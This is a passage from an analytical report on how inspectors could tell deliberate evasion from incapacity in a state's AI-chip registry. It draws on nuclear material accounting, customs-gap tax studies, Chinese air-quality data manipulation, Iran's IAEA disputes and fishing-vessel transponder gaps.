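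Inspectors need a separate test for each strategy. They can use MUF to detect diversion when the operator reports honest figures. To detect false figures, they measure a random sample of the material themselves and add up the differences between the operator's results and their own to get a statistic called D. They can also combine the tests by subtracting D from MUF, a method that *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* extends to a series of accounting periods. For chips, the equivalent of D is a comparison between the state's registry and a source the state did not produce, such as the exporter's shipping records or the inspectors' own count.

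### How small losses add up

Material can leave a plant all at once or a little at a time. A single large loss triggers an alarm, and inspectors can look for its cause on a particular date. The cause may be a spill, a misplaced drum or a typing error. A small loss doesn't trigger an alarm because it is within the measurement error. But if small losses keep occurring, chance becomes a poor explanation, so a run of them is more informative about theft than a single large loss.

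Suppose a thief takes an amount of material each month equal to half the standard deviation of the monthly measurement error. After one month, nobody could tell the loss from ordinary error. After 36 months, the thief has taken 18 times the monthly standard deviation. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total is only √36 = 6 times the monthly figure. The missing material is now three times the standard deviation of the total error, which is enough for an alarm.

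Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*, simulated such a theft at a plant that lost 25 grams in every accounting period. The first ten balances ranged from −109 to +76 grams, and the plant seemed to have gained material in the two periods with negative balances. The ten balances added up to 152 grams, with a standard deviation of 100. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm required a total of 165 grams to raise an alarm, so it missed the theft of 250 grams.

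They then tried a sequential test, which has three possible results: diversion, no diversion, or not enough data yet. After ten balances, the result was still "not enough data". After the twelfth, the running total reached 271 grams, close to the true loss of 300, and the test correctly indicated diversion. Inspectors who close the case every time a single balance looks normal would have missed the diversion. Burr and colleagues likewise note that current tests are less likely to detect a diversion when the thief spreads it over several periods.

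Adding up the balances doesn't remove every kind of honest error, however. If a scale reads 0.5% low every time, its errors accumulate just as losses from repeated theft would. A long run of discrepancies in one direction therefore shows a persistent cause, which could be a bad scale rather than theft.

### Eleven errors out of twelve

The same reasoning applies to a chip registry. Suppose inspectors compare the state's registry with what they find at 60 sites and discover 12 errors. Eleven understate the number of chips and one overstates it. A sign test uses only the direction of the errors, not their size.

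If each error is equally likely to go either way, the 12 errors have 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely sequences of directions. Twelve of these contain exactly 11 understatements and one contains 12, so the chance of 11 or more is 13/4,096, or about 0.3%.

As with a refused inspection, the probability of evasion depends on the likelihood ratio and the prior odds, so this result does not mean that the state has only a 0.3% chance of being honest.

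Suppose 95% of an evader's errors are understatements. The chance that exactly 11 of 12 errors are understatements is then 34%, compared with 0.29% for an honest state whose errors are equally likely to go either way. The likelihood ratio is about 116. If the odds of evasion started at 1 to 4, as in the earlier example, the probability of evasion rises from 20% to 97%.

The main flaw is the assumption that honest errors are evenly split between understatements and overstatements. A forgotten item always lowers the total, and a weak ministry probably omits items more often than it overcounts them, although honest overstatements happen too, for example when two offices list the same server or nobody removes scrapped chips from the registry. If 80% of honest errors are understatements, the chance of 11 or more understatements in 12 errors is 27% rather than 0.3%. The likelihood ratio for exactly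 11 falls from 116 to about 1.7, and the probability of evasion rises only from 20% to 29%.

The way inspectors look for errors can also bias the result. If they search only for undeclared halls, they will find only understatements. To find overstatements, they have to visit declared sites and check whether all the listed chips are there. The 12 errors also may not be independent. If 11 come from a single customs form that has no box for AI chips, those 11 all result from one mistake.

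### Plutonium that never left the plant

Some honest errors in nuclear accounting have been large and have run in one direction for years. In January 2003, Japanese government scientists said that the reprocessing plant at Tokai should have extracted 206 kg more plutonium than it had. The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes since 1977, so about 3% of the expected total was missing.

By April, the government had explained most of the gap, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). It found that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed in storage, and 12 kg had probably stayed in discarded fuel tubes. All three causes lowered the amount of plutonium the plant extracted, so they would have looked like a pattern in a sign test.

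They left 59 kg unexplained. The science ministry pointed to the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces in its fuel. An estimate about 0.8% too high for every batch would account for all of it. This is plausible, but it also shows why accounting alone cannot rule out theft. The IAEA had other evidence, since it had inspected the plant from the start and had agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste at random. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

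About 70 kg of plutonium had also gone missing at Tokai in the 1990s. It turned out to be dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium (WISE, *PU no longer unaccounted for?*, 1994). In a later case, Britain's Sellafield plant could not account for nearly 30 kg. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said that this was within international standards and that no evidence suggested a real loss (Los Angeles Times, *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*).

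The explanations at Tokai were useful because they gave the plutonium's location, so someone could go and look. Inspectors can ask the ministry that missed the hall for an explanation that can also be checked. If the ministry blames a customs form with no box for AI chips, other shipments that used the form should also be missing from the registry, including shipments nobody would want to hide.

### Better comparisons

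The most direct remedy is to measure how lopsided the state's errors are when it has nothing to gain. The ministry that keeps the chip registry might also keep one for hospital scanners. If inspectors find 50 errors in the scanner registry and 40 are understatements, then 80% understatements is a reasonable baseline for the chip registry. Inspectors should also check that nobody has a reason to hide scanners. If the country taxes them heavily, for example, importers may be understating those too.

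An estimate from 50 errors is rough. The true rate could easily be 70% or 90%, which would make the chance of 11 or more understatements out of 12 about 9% or 66%, respectively. Collecting more errors from the chip registry also helps. If 44 out of 48 are understatements, the proportion is the same as 11 out of 12, but with a baseline of 80% the chance of at least that many is only about 2.5%.

Inspectors should also separate omissions from altered figures. Forgetting can explain why a hall is missing from the registry, but not why an invoice for 4,000 chips became an invoice for 400 office computers. A typing error might remove a zero, but typing errors also add zeros, and they don't usually make the same change in the invoice, the customs form and the power contract.

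Suppose eight of the 12 errors are omissions and four are wrong figures, three too low and one too high. If wrong figures are equally likely to be too low or too high, the chance that at least three of the four are too low is 31%. The omissions account for nearly all of the apparent pattern. The inspectors would learn more by comparing the rate of omissions with the scanner registry and finding out who changed the four figures and when.

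A state may be evading deliberately even if none of its figures were altered. An evader who understands the inspectors' reasoning will prefer to leave things out, because an omission is easier to excuse. Altered figures don't prove that the state evaded deliberately either, since the company that owns the hall could have forged the invoice before the ministry saw it.

Another remedy is to check whether the errors grow with the gain from cheating. A tired clerk has no reason to make larger mistakes when there is more to gain from them. This test can work even when honest errors tend to favor one side, as long as they do so about equally throughout the records. Economists have used it to study smuggling.

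### China's missing imports

When Hong Kong ships goods to mainland China, customs authorities on both sides record the trade. Exporters in Hong Kong have little reason to lie about the value, but importers in China can save tax by understating it. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared the two sets of records for 1,663 products in 1998. For each product they calculated

gap = log(exports that Hong Kong recorded) − log(imports that China recorded),

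and compared it with the Chinese tax rate, meaning the tariff plus value-added tax.

The gap between recorded exports and recorded imports grew by about 3% for each percentage point of tax. This estimate implies that the ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports is about 80% higher for a product taxed at 50% than for one taxed at 30%. Most of the effect occurred at tax rates above 34%, perhaps because evasion has fixed costs and isn't worthwhile at low rates.

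A test of direction alone would have missed this. The average gap was slightly negative, meaning that China typically recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports. Evasion should produce the opposite. The gap was probably negative because Hong Kong also forwards huge quantities of goods from elsewhere, and Chinese customs counted some of them as Hong Kong's own. That mistake affected the average gap, but it shouldn't have made the gap grow with the tax rate, because the same tax applied to goods of either origin.

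Fisman and Wei also found that, for a given tax on a product, the gap was larger when similar products had lower taxes. We would expect this if importers were relabeling goods as the lower-taxed kind. Smugglers of chip servers also relabel their goods. In 1996, the average gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the least taxed. After China made furniture taxes uniform in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%. Where a product was fully exempt from tariffs, a higher official rate had almost no effect on the gap.

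The furniture and exemption results make the study more convincing than the main correlation alone would. Some other property of highly taxed goods might make them hard to record, but it would be odd for that difficulty to disappear along with the tax advantage.

The study is a limited model for inspectors. The tax rate explained only about 2% of the variation in the gaps, so the method can reveal evasion across a thousand products without showing which shipments were false. The results also depend on how the gap is measured. The abstract of the 2001 working paper said that taxes on similar products had an even stronger effect on the gap in physical quantities than on the gap in value. In the final version, a product's own tax had no clear effect on the quantity gap until the analysis accounted for relabeling. The study concluded that importers mostly understated prices and mislabeled goods,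 and found no clear sign that they understated the total quantity.

The method also cannot show who cheated. Importers had the obvious motive, but some customs officials may have helped them, and Fisman and Wei mention that China had executed both importers and officials for tariff evasion. The errors in China's official records were large and grew with the gain from cheating, but whether or not officials helped, that gain went to private firms at the state's expense. An analyst who assumed that the state falsified its statistics for its own benefit would have wrongly blamed the state.

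For the chip registry, inspectors could compare exporters' records with the state's records for several types of chip. If the state's records omit 5% of old graphics cards and 50% of the newest AI chips, the state may be hiding the AI chips, or its registry may be running six months behind, which would affect the newest chips more because they arrived most recently. To tell which, inspectors could check whether other recent imports are missing too, or wait six months and compare again.

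### Readings just below a limit

Sometimes cheaters benefit from misreporting a figure only if the change moves it across a threshold. They then have a strong reason to change figures that are slightly on the wrong side, but little reason to change most others. This can produce bunching, an unusual concentration of reports just on the favorable side of the threshold.

Chinese cities had such a threshold for air pollution. The government called a day a "blue-sky day" if the city's pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring got full marks for air quality if more than 85% of its days qualified, and these marks could affect officials' careers. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) examined daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010, including confidential figures for each pollutant. They focused on PM10, the small airborne particles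 that caused about three-quarters of the failed days. The limit for PM10 was 150 micrograms per cubic meter.

Bunching alone would not have shown that cities falsified their readings. A city can close factories or restrict energy use when it is close to the limit, which leads to more days below it with no false reports. But a city cannot control its air to the last microgram, because wind and other conditions vary. Honest efforts should therefore produce a smooth hump below the limit, not a sudden drop exactly at it. (A company choosing the size of a training run has much finer control, so a run reported just under a threshold is harder to interpret.)

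The researchers estimated how common readings were just below and just above the limit, then tested whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. They found a suspicious drop in 61 cities, about 55% of the sample. At the significance level they used, they would have expected about six by chance alone. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61 cities, but Shanghai was not.

The researchers also used baselines of the kind the chip inspectors need. Sulfur dioxide caused fewer than 10% of the failed days, so cities had less to gain by falsifying its readings, and 26 cities showed a drop for it. When the researchers tested PM10 at artificial limits of 100 and 200 micrograms, where a lower reading earned no reward, they found essentially no drops. Bad instrument design could explain a gap somewhere in the readings, but it is very unlikely to explain gaps in dozens of cities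 exactly where the reward began.

In a separate test, Ghanem and Zhang compared 13 pairs of neighboring cities on days with similar weather. The suspicious differences between paired cities occurred mostly on clear days with little wind, when a false report would be hardest for residents to notice. This test is weaker because it assumes that neighboring cities with the same weather also have the same pollution.

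A city could also get below the limit by deliberately omitting readings rather than falsifying them. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings per day, so officials could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. Suppose half the hours measured 130 micrograms and half measured 190. The true average is 160, which fails. Discarding seven of the dirty hours lowers it to about 148, which passes, and still leaves 17 hours of real readings. Inspectors could detect this by checking whether officials reported more equipment failures when the air was dirty.

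Ghanem and Zhang acknowledge that the method would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this would shift the whole distribution and leave no drop at the limit. The method also needs a lot of data. Each city had up to ten years of daily readings, whereas a state might declare only a few dozen data centers. Inspectors could apply the method to hourly power readings from those data centers, but probably not to the list of declared sites.

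### Who changed the pollution readings?

Ghanem and Zhang attributed the suspicious readings to local governments, reasoning that the national monitoring center had no stake in any city's results and had compiled the reports faithfully. However, they relied on what the center's own officials told them, which is weak evidence about whether the national government took part.

Later evidence supports their conclusion. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that in late 2016, authorities arrested five local environmental officials in Xi'an for tampering with air-quality detectors, including by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes. The article also describes consultants who specialized in faking emissions data. Both officials and businesses could therefore corrupt pollution records, though city air readings and factory emissions reports are different kinds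 of data.

Independent measurements provide another check. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a study that compared readings from local governments' stations in five large cities with those from monitors at US embassies and consulates, and found statistically significant differences.

The best later test came when China's central government introduced automatic monitoring, which sent readings straight from the instruments and made them much harder to manipulate. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared reported pollution before and after each city switched. Their published study covered 654 stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association. Reported PM10 rose when the automatic system started, but satellite data showed no change in actual pollution. Unlike the threshold test, this comparison can detect a city that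 lowered all its readings by the same amount.

The two studies disagree about whether richer cities cheated more. Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found that richer cities under-reported less. They measured different things, which may explain some of the conflict. The threshold test shows how confident we can be that a city's data has a drop at the limit, not how much pollution the city hid. Comparing the data from before and after automation measures that amount more directly, so it is probably the better guide to which cities cheated most.

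The national government's decision to automate suggests that it wanted accurate figures, at least by then. It is less clear whether it had tolerated false ones earlier. Researchers publicly questioned Beijing's readings in 2008, and the environment ministry announced the automatic system in 2012, according to *E vs G*, a paper on environmental policy and company accounts. Four years is long enough to suspect that the government tolerated false readings, but it might also have needed that time to confirm the problem and plan a new national monitoring system.

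## Concealment more skilled than the state's other work

Hiding 4,000 AI chips for a year is harder than changing a figure in a registry, which anyone with access can do. Suppose the ministry says that nine people can't keep the chip registry up to date, yet inspectors have to trace the owner of the undeclared hall through three companies in three countries. The invoice for the chips lists refrigeration equipment, and the customs form, tax return and power contract all describe a cold-storage warehouse, which would explain the large electricity bill.

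A state that can keep four false records consistent could presumably keep one honest register. If its register is nonetheless poor, the state seems to have chosen where to use its skill. This reasoning only works if the state did the concealing and did it better than its ordinary work, and inspectors can easily be wrong about either.

### Whose skill is it?

Four matching records may all come from one lie, even if they look like the work of an organized team. Customs officers copy descriptions from invoices, and accountants copy them into tax returns, so an importer who forges the invoice doesn't have to forge the other two. The power contract is stronger evidence of organized concealment if the utility's engineers visited the building, because they should have noticed that it had no freezers. Inspectors should count only the records that someone would have had to falsify separately.

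Skilled concealment is strong evidence against incapacity but much weaker evidence that the government was responsible. In the earlier invented example of 100 undeclared halls, suppose several independent records are false in 12 of the 30 private cases, eight of the 20 toleration cases, seven of the 10 deliberate cases and one of the 40 incapacity cases. In that one incapacity case, the owner was dodging a tax and the ministry would have missed the hall anyway. Finding such records raises the odds of deliberate evasion over incapacity from 1:4 to 7:1. But deliberate evasion still accounts for only seven of the 28 halls with such records, or 25%, while private evasion accounts for 12.

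To tell whether a government or a company is behind the concealment, inspectors can look for steps that need a government's powers. A company can forge an invoice and set up shell companies. It would have more trouble getting the land office to delete a building from its records, the utility to close its files and the police to guard the deliveries. It might bribe one official, but bribing three agencies at once is expensive and risky.

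### Measuring a state's ordinary work

Inspectors also need a baseline for how competent the state usually is. One possible source is the reporting under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which calls for trade controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A UN committee summarizes each state's laws and enforcement in a table. In *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) counted about 119 countries for which the committee had confirmed a way to enforce rules on goods in transit. They counted 88 for transshipment, where goods change vehicles on the way to another country, although many countries cite the same law for both. They also found that some countries had the right law but had never reported it. A blank in the table may therefore mean only that the state did not report its law, and an entry does not show that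 the state can enforce the law listed.

The index is a broader measure that ranks 200 countries and territories by how well they control trade in sensitive goods, using 104 indicators and a maximum of 1,300 points. Iran ranks 198th with 24 points, against an average of 579. There looks to be an enormous gap between Iran's skill in controlling trade and its skill in nuclear engineering.

But part of the gap is circular. The index deducts points when a government deliberately undermines trade controls, so a low score can reflect evasion as well as weakness. Using such a score to show that an evader is incompetent at everything else counts the evasion twice. Russia scores 155 out of 200 for its ability to monitor trade, almost the same as Germany's 156, but −105 out of 400 for enforcement, compared with Germany's 332. Russia evidently has a working customs service, and its enforcement score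 probably reflects what its government wants more than its ability to enforce.

Inspectors could use the monitoring score alone, since it covers practical measures such as electronic customs declarations and consignment tracking. Iran scores 70, and the average country about 108. But this score also includes political stability and state control of the economy, and some of the data was several years old. The index relies on public information, so it excludes the abilities of domestic intelligence agencies, which a government might well use to hide a data hall.

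As with the hospital scanners, the state's records of goods that nobody would hide would be a better baseline. Inspectors could check how often the customs form, the tax return and the power contract agree for 50 printing presses. Suppose an evader's false records would agree 90% of the time. If the records also agree for 45 of the 50 presses, consistent paperwork is normal in that country and the likelihood ratio is 1. If they agree for only 10, the hall's consistent paperwork is suspicious and the ratio is 90%/20% = 4.5.

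### Iran's cleared sites

Iran has a long record of both skilled nuclear work and disputed declarations. After public revelations in 2002 exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, inspectors asked to visit the Kalaye Electric Company. *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (Ford 2012) reports that Iran delayed the visit while it extensively renovated the site, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with undeclared uranium. It had passed off this deliberate evasion as carelessness by blaming some of the missing uranium on evaporation from leaky valves.

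Since 2019, the IAEA has investigated four other sites. Its February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), describes what the agency thinks happened at each. Iran replied in June with its own explanations, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| Site | The IAEA's assessment | Changes to the site | Iran's explanation |
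|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling and chemical processing of undeclared uranium metal | Clearing and leveling in 2003–2004 | The city needed the land for an expressway |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999–2003 | Demolition of most buildings in 2004 | A sodium sulfate plant that closed because it was uneconomic |
| Marivan | Explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors | Demolition of buildings after the IAEA began asking questions | Scavengers took the metal, and the explosions disposed of old munitions |
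| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or contaminated equipment | Scraping and landscaping from November 2018 | A scrap and warehouse site, where saboteurs probably left the uranium |

The cleaning was incomplete at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where inspectors found man-made uranium particles. But they did not take samples at Varamin until 2020, about 16 years after the demolition. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that Lavisan-Shian was cleared so thoroughly that sampling was impossible. Iran also refused to let inspectors examine the rubble.

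The most informative detail is how Iran moved out of Varamin. According to Albright and colleagues' summary of the IAEA's account, Iran sorted the plant's equipment and material into 13 shipping containers by how contaminated they were, and considered five of the containers essential. If that is right, someone knew what the plant contained and how contaminated it was. An honest declaration would have required much of the same information. Comparing the move with a declaration is better than using a national ranking because both tasks involve the same equipment at the same time.

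Iran's reply also quotes the IAEA as acknowledging that Iran continues to cooperate on routine safeguards. Iran presents this as a sign of good faith, but it also suggests that Iran can account for uranium when it wants to. Iran says that it declared everything, not that it was unable to, so the dispute is mainly about whether it broke the rules at all.

Iran's cover stories were weaker than its demolition work. Inspectors found no trace of sodium sulfate at Varamin, and Iran could only answer that this didn't prove none had ever been there. The IAEA complained that some of Iran's explanations contradicted each other. One possible reason is that the officials who answered the questions didn't know what the sites had been for. Inspectors who expected every part of a concealment to be skilled would have cleared Iran too quickly.

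### What the IAEA found, and what others infer

On May 31, 2025, the IAEA sent its member states a comprehensive report on the four sites. It concluded that three of them were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material (quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025)). Turquzabad stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from that program between 2009 and 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025).

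The agency's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance on June 12. Its resolution has the same title as the February report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board based the finding on Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and sites. In the preamble, it referred to "activities consistent with concealment efforts", including clearing sites and giving inaccurate explanations.

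The IAEA could not determine whether Iran had used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared material or kept it hidden. It also didn't know where the items from Turquzabad had gone. The Board said the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons, but it did not find that Iran had diverted anything. Like the US policy on prevented end-use checks, the Board's finding did not require proof of motive.

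Albright and colleagues go further. They identify the program as the Amad Plan, a name the IAEA did not use in its comprehensive report, and describe it as a crash effort to build nuclear weapons. They argue that weapons work continued on a smaller scale after the plan formally ended in 2003, and they call Iran's conduct an "elaborate, ongoing cover-up". They also infer that Iran tore down buildings at Marivan in a hurry because it had planned to make neutron sources for a weapon there. The IAEA concluded that Iran had such a plan, but the reason for the demolition is the analysts' inference. That inference is plausible because the demolition followed a request for access.

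They also mention that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained the agency's confidential documents, including questions inspectors intended to ask. This helps more in identifying who was responsible, because a private company hiding some equipment would be unlikely to obtain such documents.

Iran objects that much of the case rests on forged documents from Israel, and that the Board closed its investigation of past activities in 2015. In *Iran response to IAEA Board report* (2025), a long-standing member of the IAEA's safeguards staff rejects Iran's charge that the safeguards department is political, but writes that some of Iran's points "ring true". Intelligence from an enemy deserves suspicion, but the uranium particles came from the IAEA's own samples, and UN News (2025) reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for them at Varamin, Marivan or Turquzabad.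 The agency had stopped pursuing the Marivan particles in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation, but it did not change its view of what had happened there. Sabotage could explain uranium at a site but not the demolition, for which Iran needs a second innocent explanation.

Gaps in inspection since then are harder to interpret. Israel struck Iran in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. By June 2026, Iran was restricting access to bombed nuclear sites, and the IAEA called the lack of access a proliferation concern (Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026)). A government that expects more air strikes has reason to keep outsiders away from such sites even if it has nothing illegal there, so the restrictions are weaker evidence of evasion than the demolitions before the war.

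### Skill that a state can buy

Libya, which lacked Iran's engineering expertise, bought centrifuge technology and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. The network's middlemen arranged much of the manufacturing and shipping abroad. Libya gave up the program in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts.

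An inspector who judged Libya's abilities by the smuggling network's work would have overrated them, but would have been right about Libya's intentions, because its leaders had ordered the purchases. As Libya shows, a state can be both incapable and deliberately evasive, so one that evades the rules may still be telling the truth about its hopeless record-keeping. But a state that can pay smugglers can also pay for registry software and customs advisers, so its spending shows its priorities. To draw that conclusion, inspectors must establish that the state was the customer, since a company could hire the same middlemen.

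Libya ranks 192nd in the index, but that ranking reflects the country in 2022 and 2023, after years of civil conflict, so it is little help in judging the government that dealt with Khan.

Several of the countries that Khan's network shipped through had no laws controlling strategic exports. In 2007, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have let it label such countries "destinations of diversion concern" and scrutinize trade with them more closely. According to Albright and colleagues, the countries it had in mind then created control systems, so the department never needed to finalize the rule. This suggests that they had lacked controls partly because controls were not a priority, although writing a law is easier than enforcing it.

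Private smugglers may also be better at hiding goods than a willing state is at finding them. Their usual methods include naming a false end user, shipping through a third country and routing the payment through another. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) point out in *A Strategic Challenge* that Russia's purchases after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine challenged even countries with strong trade controls. If countries like these miss smuggled goods, the hall's three shell companies are weak evidence that the ministry was complicit.

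### Telling a disabled device from a broken one

A simpler way to hide something is to turn off the device that reports it. If a chip or power meter in the hall stops sending data, the ministry will probably say it broke. Researchers who track fishing boats also have to work out whether a missing signal was deliberate. Many boats carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their position to prevent collisions. Captains can switch it off, but signals also disappear because of interference, poor satellite coverage or the change from shore antennas to satellites.

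Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to distinguish deliberate gaps in vessels' transponder signals from other gaps, using more than 3.7 billion messages from 2017 to 2019. To exclude the gaps that were hardest to interpret, they kept only those that lasted at least 12 hours, began more than 50 nautical miles from shore and occurred where satellites normally picked up more than 10 positions per vessel per day. They then flagged a gap as deliberate if the boat had sent at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before it. A transponder that works well and suddenly goes silent for half a day, in an area with good reception, has probably been switched off.

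This left 55,368 suspected cases, which hid between 3% and 6% of the fleet's time at sea. Against a test set of known deliberate cases, the model wrongly flagged 3.72% of the innocent gaps. Its precision, the share of flagged gaps that really were deliberate, was 0.86. The researchers also report a combined score of 0.739, which depends on precision P and on recall R, the share of deliberate gaps that the model catches:

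1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R) = 0.739.

With P = 0.86, R is about 0.47, so the model missed roughly half of the deliberate gaps. This was the tradeoff for keeping false alarms low. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.0372 ≈ 13 in favor of a deliberate shutdown.

But a deliberate shutdown isn't necessarily illegal. Welch and colleagues found many suspected shutdowns near Argentina, West Africa and the Northwest Pacific, where illegal fishing is a known problem. One boat, the Oyang 77, stopped broadcasting its position nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it. But US trawlers also stopped broadcasting off Alaska, in one of the most closely managed fisheries in the world. They were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, since US authorities could still track them through a separate system. Tuna boats often stopped broadcasting in waters with pirates.

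A similar model for chips or meters would need devices that report often, so that inspectors know how well each one was working before it stopped reporting. It would also need a record of power cuts and network failures at each site, which would serve the same purpose as the satellite coverage map. Examples of shutdowns known to be deliberate would be the hardest to obtain. Inspectors could ask operators to switch off some meters on random days without telling the analysts, though cooperative operators won't behave quite like evaders. Legitimate secrecy would be less of a problem if the devices reported through a confidential channel that competitors couldn't read, as the trawlers' second system does.

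Even an equally accurate model would produce mostly false alarms if cheating were rare. Suppose 1,000 meters each fail innocently twice a year, and operators deliberately switch off a meter 10 times a year in total. The model would flag about 74 of the 2,000 innocent failures and five of the deliberate shutdowns, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. A flag would justify sending a technician but not imposing a penalty. Evaders could also learn the rule and avoid being flagged. A captain who sent only 13 positions in the 12 hours before a gap would escape the model, and an operator could make a meter unreliable for a day before turning it off.

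### Concealment that nobody finds

Known cases are also a biased sample, because inspectors find clumsy concealment more often. Suppose there are 100 hidden halls, half hidden clumsily and half with skill. If inspectors find 60% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilled ones, the record will contain 30 clumsy cases and five skilled ones. Skilled concealment will then make up about 14% of known cases, but half of all cases.

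The bias depends on how cases come to light. When a defector exposes a program, as Hussein Kamil did in Iraq, the quality of its false invoices hardly matters. Inspectors who want to know how well states can hide programs should therefore give extra weight to cases revealed by defectors or captured archives.

Other discovered halls are a reasonable comparison for a hall that inspectors have found. The bias does more harm when a search finds nothing. Suppose the probability of a hidden hall is 20% before a search. Someone who assumes that hidden halls resemble the known cases would expect the search to find 53% of them, so finding nothing would lower their estimate to 11%. With the true mix, the search would find 35%, and the probability would fall to 14%. If this state is known to be skilled, the search would find 10%, and the probability would fall only to 18%.

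## Violations concentrated on the most valuable capabilities

When inspectors find several violations in one state, they can check whether the violations mostly involve the most valuable capabilities. An understaffed ministry is likely to lose track of hospital scanners and old servers as well as AI chips. Leaders who cheat to gain an advantage have no reason to hide old servers, so their violations are likely to cluster where the gain is greatest. Analysts of nuclear cases reason similarly when they ask whether an undeclared activity would help to build a weapon.

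However, smugglers also prefer valuable goods, and inspectors search hardest for them. Either tendency can concentrate detected violations on the most valuable capabilities without any help from the government.

### Eight breaches out of twelve

The test compares the share of breaches in strategic categories with the share we would expect from exposure, meaning the opportunities for a breach that each category offers:

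concentration = strategic share of breaches / strategic share of exposure.

Suppose a state must track imports in 200 categories of equipment, ten of which, including AI chips, are strategic. Inspectors find 12 breaches, eight of them in the strategic categories. If exposure is measured by the number of categories, the strategic ones make up 5% of exposure and 67% of breaches. The concentration, which is the ratio of the second share to the first, is about 13.

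If every breach were equally likely to fall in any category, the chance of exactly eight strategic breaches would be 495 × 0.05^8 × 0.95^4, where 495 is the number of ways to choose eight breaches from 12. Adding the much smaller chances of nine to 12 strategic breaches gives about a one in 62 million chance of at least eight.

Incapacity remains a possible explanation, because when a government can't enforce its rules, traders decide what gets through, and they choose profitable goods. If the strategic categories account for 60% of all smuggling profits and breaches occur in proportion to profit, the concentration is only 1.1, and the chance of eight or more strategic breaches is 44%.

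The likelihood ratio depends just as much on the alternative to deliberate evasion. Suppose a government that directed the evasion would put 80% of its breaches in strategic categories. The chance that exactly eight of 12 breaches fall in those categories is then 13%. Compared with breaches spread evenly over the categories, this gives a likelihood ratio of about 8 million in favor of deliberate evasion. Compared with breaches that follow profit, where the chance is 21%, the ratio is 0.62, which would lower a 20% prior probability of deliberate evasion to about 14%.

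The concentration of violations on the most valuable capabilities shows that somebody had a motive, but not whether it was the government. Commercial and government motives are also connected. If a country's AI developers will pay twice the legal price for chips, traders will smuggle chips in without an order from anyone, and the government may welcome this.

To tell whether profit or strategy drives breaches, inspectors can pair each strategic good with an ordinary one that is about as profitable and as easy to hide. If breaches follow profit alone, about half should involve the strategic goods. Out of 12 breaches, eight or more would involve strategic goods 19% of the time, which is unremarkable, but 11 or more would do so only 0.3% of the time.

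A breach that loses money is more suspicious than a profitable one. If the owner of the undeclared hall paid twice the market price for 4,000 chips and sells no computing, profit probably isn't the motive, and inspectors should find out who covers the losses. They should also check which goods the rules cover. If a rule controls only the most advanced chips, every breach will involve strategically valuable goods, and inspectors will have no breaches involving less valuable goods for comparison.

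### Searching where the stakes are highest

Inspectors can make breaches look concentrated when they aren't. Suppose a state has committed 200 breaches, of which 10 are strategic, the 5% we would expect from the number of categories. The inspectors care most about AI chips, so they find eight of the 10 strategic breaches and only four of the other 190. Their report will list 12 breaches, eight of them strategic, as in the example above.

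Auditors can avoid this bias by choosing some of their checks at random. Suppose they draw 300 import records from the strategic categories and 300 from the rest, and find 12 breaches in the strategic group and two in the other. If breaches were equally common in both groups, there would be about a 0.6% chance of a result at least this lopsided toward strategic goods. The checks have to be equally thorough, because spending two days on a chip import and an hour on a scanner would reintroduce the bias.

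Random audits take many checks to find few breaches. This one took 600 to find 14. Inspectors should also sample from exporters' shipping records, since an unrecorded data hall would not appear in the state's own records. Even a perfect audit removes only the search bias, because smugglers will still prefer profitable goods.

### European goods on the way to Russia

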